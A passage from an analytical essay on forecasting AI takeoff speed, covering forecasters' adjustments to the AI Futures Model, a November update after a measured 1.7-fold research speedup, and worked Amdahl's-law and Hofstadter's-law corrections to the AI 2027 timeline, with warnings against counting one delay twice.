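chance by 2030 = 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

chance by 2035 = 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

Halstead didn't present his cuts this way, and other combinations give the same totals. For example, the slower world could have a weight of 50% and chances of 50% and 70%. But its weight must be at least about 14%, because reducing 70% to 60% would take that much weight even if the slower world had no chance of an Automated Coder by 2030. If the slower world is the only correction, his modest-looking cuts therefore imply at least a one-in-seven chance that the model is badly wrong.

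### Adjusting the speed of the takeoff

All three forecasters made the model's takeoff results faster overall, mainly because the model leaves out automated hardware research. In December 2025, Lifland raised the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The three-year figure rose more because new hardware takes time to build. Kokotajlo also shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

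Halstead estimated the time from an Automated Coder to an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task, which the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI. He applied separate rules to slow and fast takeoffs. To allow for automated hardware research, he gave each simulation a maximum length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for unknown serial bottlenecks, he also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations. The next table shows how these rules change takeoffs of different lengths.

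| Takeoff in the original simulation | After Halstead's adjustments | New average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months in a quarter of cases | 3.75 months |
| 1 year | No change | 1 year |
| 4 years | 2 years in a quarter of cases | 3.5 years |
| 20 years | 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, equally likely | 9.25 years |

The minimum takeoff length is a mild correction. A very fast takeoff keeps its original length three times out of four, and one that already takes six months doesn't change. Halstead's example of a missing bottleneck is retraining, which the forecasters had only just added by simulating the leading AI's training run. The minimum protects against a few more omissions of that size, but not a step that takes two years.

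The August update also changed some assumptions about research taste. Because of the P-Zero results, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. He also raised his estimate of how valuable the best researcher's taste is compared with the median researcher's, from 3.7 times as valuable to 4 times. Both changes make takeoffs faster.

None of these forecasts includes the chance that a government or company deliberately slows AI development. Some of the forecasters had been including it and others hadn't, so in August they agreed to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. A forecast of actual dates would also need to include the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

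### The November update

Three months later, the model turned out to have underestimated how quickly AI would speed up research. Lifland and colleagues now estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of that much speedup by then had been less than 4%.

The November update reports that all its forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments slow development substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. They reached these views by comparing several methods.

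| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
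| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only histories with a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

The February 2027 date comes from simulations to which the model had assigned a low probability. The AIs in these simulations typically already have the research taste of a median human researcher. When the forecasters also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the remaining simulations accelerate more slowly.

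Keeping only the simulations that match the observations updates the model's parameters, but the surprise is also a reason to doubt the model's structure. Suppose a forecaster had put 90% weight on a model that gave the observed speedup a 4% chance, and 10% on an alternative that gave it a 30% chance. After seeing the speedup, the forecaster should put about 45% on the alternative. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error in both the parameters and the structure but reached no firm conclusion.

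The episode also counts somewhat against the earlier adjustments for unknown unknowns. In August, Lifland and Halstead had both allowed for mistakes that would make their dates later, but the first large error to appear made the dates earlier. This isn't conclusive, since no Automated Coder has arrived and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were as low as 1.3.

Some readers of METR's assessment went further than the forecasters, and others did not go as far. Cotra noted that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

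In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's report as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, draws this distinction more sharply. The AI Futures Model treats top-expert-dominating AI as a further milestone of AI research, but people who expect slow progress often say it will depend on outside factors, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's assessment has no evidence about those factors.

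Tadepalli also thinks that some of Anthropic's acceleration probably came from growth in experiment compute, which is separate from the training compute that METR had ruled out as a large factor. If AI caused only 40% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, instead of 80%, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.4.

### A corrected version of the AI 2027 takeoff

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast is simple enough to show what each correction does. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and aren't a new forecast. They start from Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians, which give about 0.86 years from superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence under the calendar-time formula.

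Under Amdahl's law, if 1% of the work stays at human speed however capable the AI becomes, a multiplier of m falls to 1/(0.01 + 0.99/m). The superhuman coder's multiplier barely changes, from 5 to 4.8, but the later multipliers fall from 25 to 20, from 250 to 72 and from 2,000 to 95.

Forecasters can apply Hofstadter's law by doubling their estimate of how long each step would take humans. This assumes a 100% overrun, which is much larger than the average of about 30% in surveys of software projects but close to the average in some datasets that include extreme cases.

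| Step | Original | 1% at human speed | Human-only times doubled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 0.40 years | 0.44 years | 0.80 years | 0.88 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 0.30 years | 0.53 years | 0.59 years | 1.07 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 0.16 years | 1.15 years | 0.32 years | 2.31 years |
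| Total | 0.86 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |

Leaving 1% of the work at human speed adds about 15 months, nearly a year of it in the last step, which contains almost all the human work and so most of the slow 1%. As a rough check, 1% of 118 years is 1.18 years, which added to the original 0.86 makes about 2.0, nearly the same total. The small difference comes from how the multiplier rises between milestones. The total is longer than the roughly twenty months under Newman's simple limit of 100, because here the slow work slows every step instead of only those where the multiplier would pass 100.

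Doubling the human-only times changes every step by the same proportion. The two corrections multiply when applied together, because 1% of twice as much work takes twice as long. The combined estimate is five times the original, but still only a little over four years for work that the forecasters thought would take humans more than a century.

Forecasters have no single way to correct for unknown unknowns. Halstead's six-month minimum would not change the original path, which already takes ten months. An unforeseen six-month wait that AI couldn't shorten would raise a total of 0.86 years to about 1.4, and a total of 4.3 years to 4.8. If a forecaster assigned a 75% chance to the original 0.86 years and a 25% chance to 4.3 years, the average would double to 1.7 years but the median would stay at 0.86.

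Corrections that speed up the takeoff matter most when it is slow. If AI-designed chips cut the last step in half, they would save only about a month on the original path, and it is hard to see how a company could build them in time. On the path with both corrections, they would save about fourteen months, reducing the total to 3.1 years.

### Counting one obstacle twice

The 4.3-year figure is right only if the two corrections represent different problems. Suppose the forecaster is concerned that people will have to approve every important change, and that these approvals will take 1.18 years in total. Adding that time once to the original path gives about 2.0 years. A forecaster who adds 1.18 years for late approvals and also leaves 1% of the work at human speed because of approvals counts the same delay twice and gets 3.2 years.

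Forecasters can easily count the same delays twice when they correct for both Hofstadter's law and Amdahl's law, because the evidence for the two corrections overlaps. Past software projects ran late partly because programmers waited for reviews, equipment and decisions. The overrun figures already include those waits, which are also what people have in mind when they apply Amdahl's law to research.

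Measurements of actual progress can lead to the same error. The 1.7-fold speedup at Anthropic is an estimate of AI's effect on overall progress, so it already includes delays from waiting for chips and people. Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Someone who mistook it for a labour acceleration and put it into Greenblatt's formula would count the shortage of compute twice and conclude that progress was only about 1.2 times as fast.

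Forecasters who adjust a trend also risk counting the same slowdown twice. Halstead pointed out that AI's poor judgement has already reduced coding uplift, so a forecast that extends the uplift trend already accounts for it. He saw a case for a further correction only if judgement improves more slowly than technical skill and becomes a tighter limit than before. Similarly, a forecaster who slows AI 2027 to 75% of its pace has already lengthened its timeline by a third. Adding the average software overrun of 30% would lengthen it by 73% in total, even though that overrun may be the reason for the slower pace.

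Forecasters can also count the same source of speed twice. The AI Futures Model did this until its forecasters corrected the error in the August update. They had assumed that current AI research was going as fast as it would with humans alone, which was harmless when AI helped very little. As AI's help grew, the model counted some of AI's contribution as human progress and then added it again, so the forecast date for an Automated Coder was too early.

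Forecasters can help avoid counting an obstacle twice by assigning it to the human-only time, the multiplier or a fixed delay before they choose any numbers. If they later build an obstacle into the model, as the AI Futures Project did with retraining, they should remove any allowance they had been making for it by judgement.
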